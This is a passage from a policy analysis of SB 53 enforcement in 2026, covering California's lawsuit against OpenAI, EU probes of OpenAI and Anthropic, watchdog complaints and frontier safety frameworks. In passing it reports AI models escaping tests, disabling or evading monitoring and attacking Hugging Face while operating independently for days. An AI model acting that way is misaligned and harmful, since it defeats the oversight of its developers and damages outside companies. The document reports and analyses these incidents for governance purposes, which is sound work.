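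Bonta's office also says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, which describes the company's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a subpoena has produced little beyond what OpenAI had already published voluntarily. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

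OpenAI's complaint about being singled out illustrates a weakness of voluntary disclosure. The lawsuit draws partly on what OpenAI chose to publish, including its finding about disabled monitoring. Bonta would have had less evidence against a company that had similar incidents but did not disclose them. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, the companies that reveal the most will attract the most scrutiny.

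The European Commission has moved more slowly, but against two companies instead of one. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November. KultureGeek reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

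The Commission asked how many incidents there were, which suggests that the reports already required in Europe had not given it the number, although it may have been checking figures it had. The main legal dispute is likely to be over the AI Act's exemption for research. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the exemption covers tests run before a model is released. The Commission could reply that providers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development. If the Commission wins that argument, European rules will cover the stage of development at which these incidents happened.

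### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Both complaints rely on published documents, so they test whether outsiders can flag possible violations by reading what developers publish.

The first dispute came in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It accepted that its framework was ambiguous on this point and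 that it had no definitive test of such autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and staff judgement.

Fortune (2026) noted in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's standard for long-range autonomy. But those were later models, so the attack doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

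The second complaint is about missing risk ratings. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, committing itself to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's next three major releases came with these ratings. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

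OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53 and says the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit the law. It might also have assigned the ratings without publishing them. That would answer the charge that it ignored its framework but leave part of the complaint unanswered, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model.

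Neither complaint has led to a publicly known penalty or court ruling under SB 53. After the first complaint, the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. Even if a court found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold for large developers.

The first year has largely borne out a prediction by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

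### What the frameworks commit companies to

The Midas Project could make its second complaint only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. Most frameworks are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

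A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54% overall, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

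Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and often used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

The scores rate the commitments in each company's framework, and a company could do more or less than it has committed to. Another team might also weight the criteria differently. Low scores are unsurprising when a young field is measured against industries with decades of practice. But the vague wording matters a great deal under SB 53, because a company that says it "may consider" pausing development cannot break that promise. A company that commits to rating every model takes on more legal risk than one that commits only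 to considering it.

If companies respond to that incentive, frameworks should become less specific over time. Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues had already found some commitments weakening without clear justification. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in a more recent index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition could explain this just as well as the law, particularly since the weakening began before the law took effect.

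The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to manage AI risks. Its indicators usefully separate safety commitments from measures to suspend or restrict a model, since a country can have many commitments and no such measures. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study does not rate companies, so it can't show which developers kept their promises. Nobody seems to have published a comparable record of how often developers have paused or restricted a model because their own frameworks required it.

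### What developers changed

After the attack, OpenAI temporarily paused some work on its most advanced models, and by 18 August it had tightened containment, widened monitoring and slowed some training, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. In August it announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Fortune reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI released the model in early September.

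The Astra pause is some evidence that compliance is more than paperwork, because crossing a threshold in its own framework apparently led OpenAI to stop work. But the account comes from OpenAI, the pause was brief, and the company was already under intense pressure over Hugging Face. The threshold was in OpenAI's older, voluntary framework, so the pause is only weak evidence that SB 53 itself changed anything. The October finding about disabled monitoring suggests that the new controls had not solved the problem.

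OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require models to be monitored, during training and testing, for conduct that could breach another company's security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes this as a reversal. Diario TI is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53 by name. Either way, a public incident changed the company's position within five weeks, and no filing under the act is known to have had a similar effect.

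### Whistleblowers as a check on confidential reports

If outsiders can't read a summary, an employee may be the only person able and willing to say it is wrong. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Critics think this is too narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), those changes removed protection for contractors.

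One reply is that the law covers the right people, because safety staff carry out the assessments and are the most likely to notice if a summary misrepresents those assessments. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, and anyone can report an incident through Cal OES's portal. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still considers the law strong and had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign.

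This reply is fairly convincing for false statements in a summary but less so for omissions. An engineer who runs training jobs might see a model evade monitoring without the safety team ever hearing about it. If the evasion breaks no law, neither statute clearly protects her if she reports it. The gap is larger for contractors because developers rely on outside firms for testing. Anthropic's three incidents began with an error in an environment that Irregular had set up, so people at Irregular were well placed to know about them. SB 53 would not have given them the protection it gives Anthropic's own safety staff, though nothing suggests that anyone at Irregular wanted to speak out and could not.

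No whistleblower is publicly known to have challenged an internal-use summary. That could mean the summaries are accurate, few people have seen them, or employees are afraid to challenge them.

### Evidence that does not exist yet

Some of the most useful evidence probably exists but is secret. Cal OES knows which developers have sent summaries, what schedules they chose and whether the summaries change from one quarter to the next. It could publish the dates the summaries arrived without revealing their contents, which would show whether developers are sending them.

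No state-mandated auditor will compare a developer's confidential summaries with its internal records until Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028. No court has yet decided what counts as a "reasonable" schedule or a breach of a framework, and Bonta's lawsuit may not settle either question because it relies on other laws.

The effect of SB 53 on safety will be hard to measure even then. The law began to apply to every large developer on the same day, so there is no similar group without the duty to compare them with, and nobody has a reliable count of how often models escaped from tests before 2026. The 80 incidents at OpenAI could reflect more capable models, worse security or a more thorough search after July. A fall in the number next year would be just as hard to explain.
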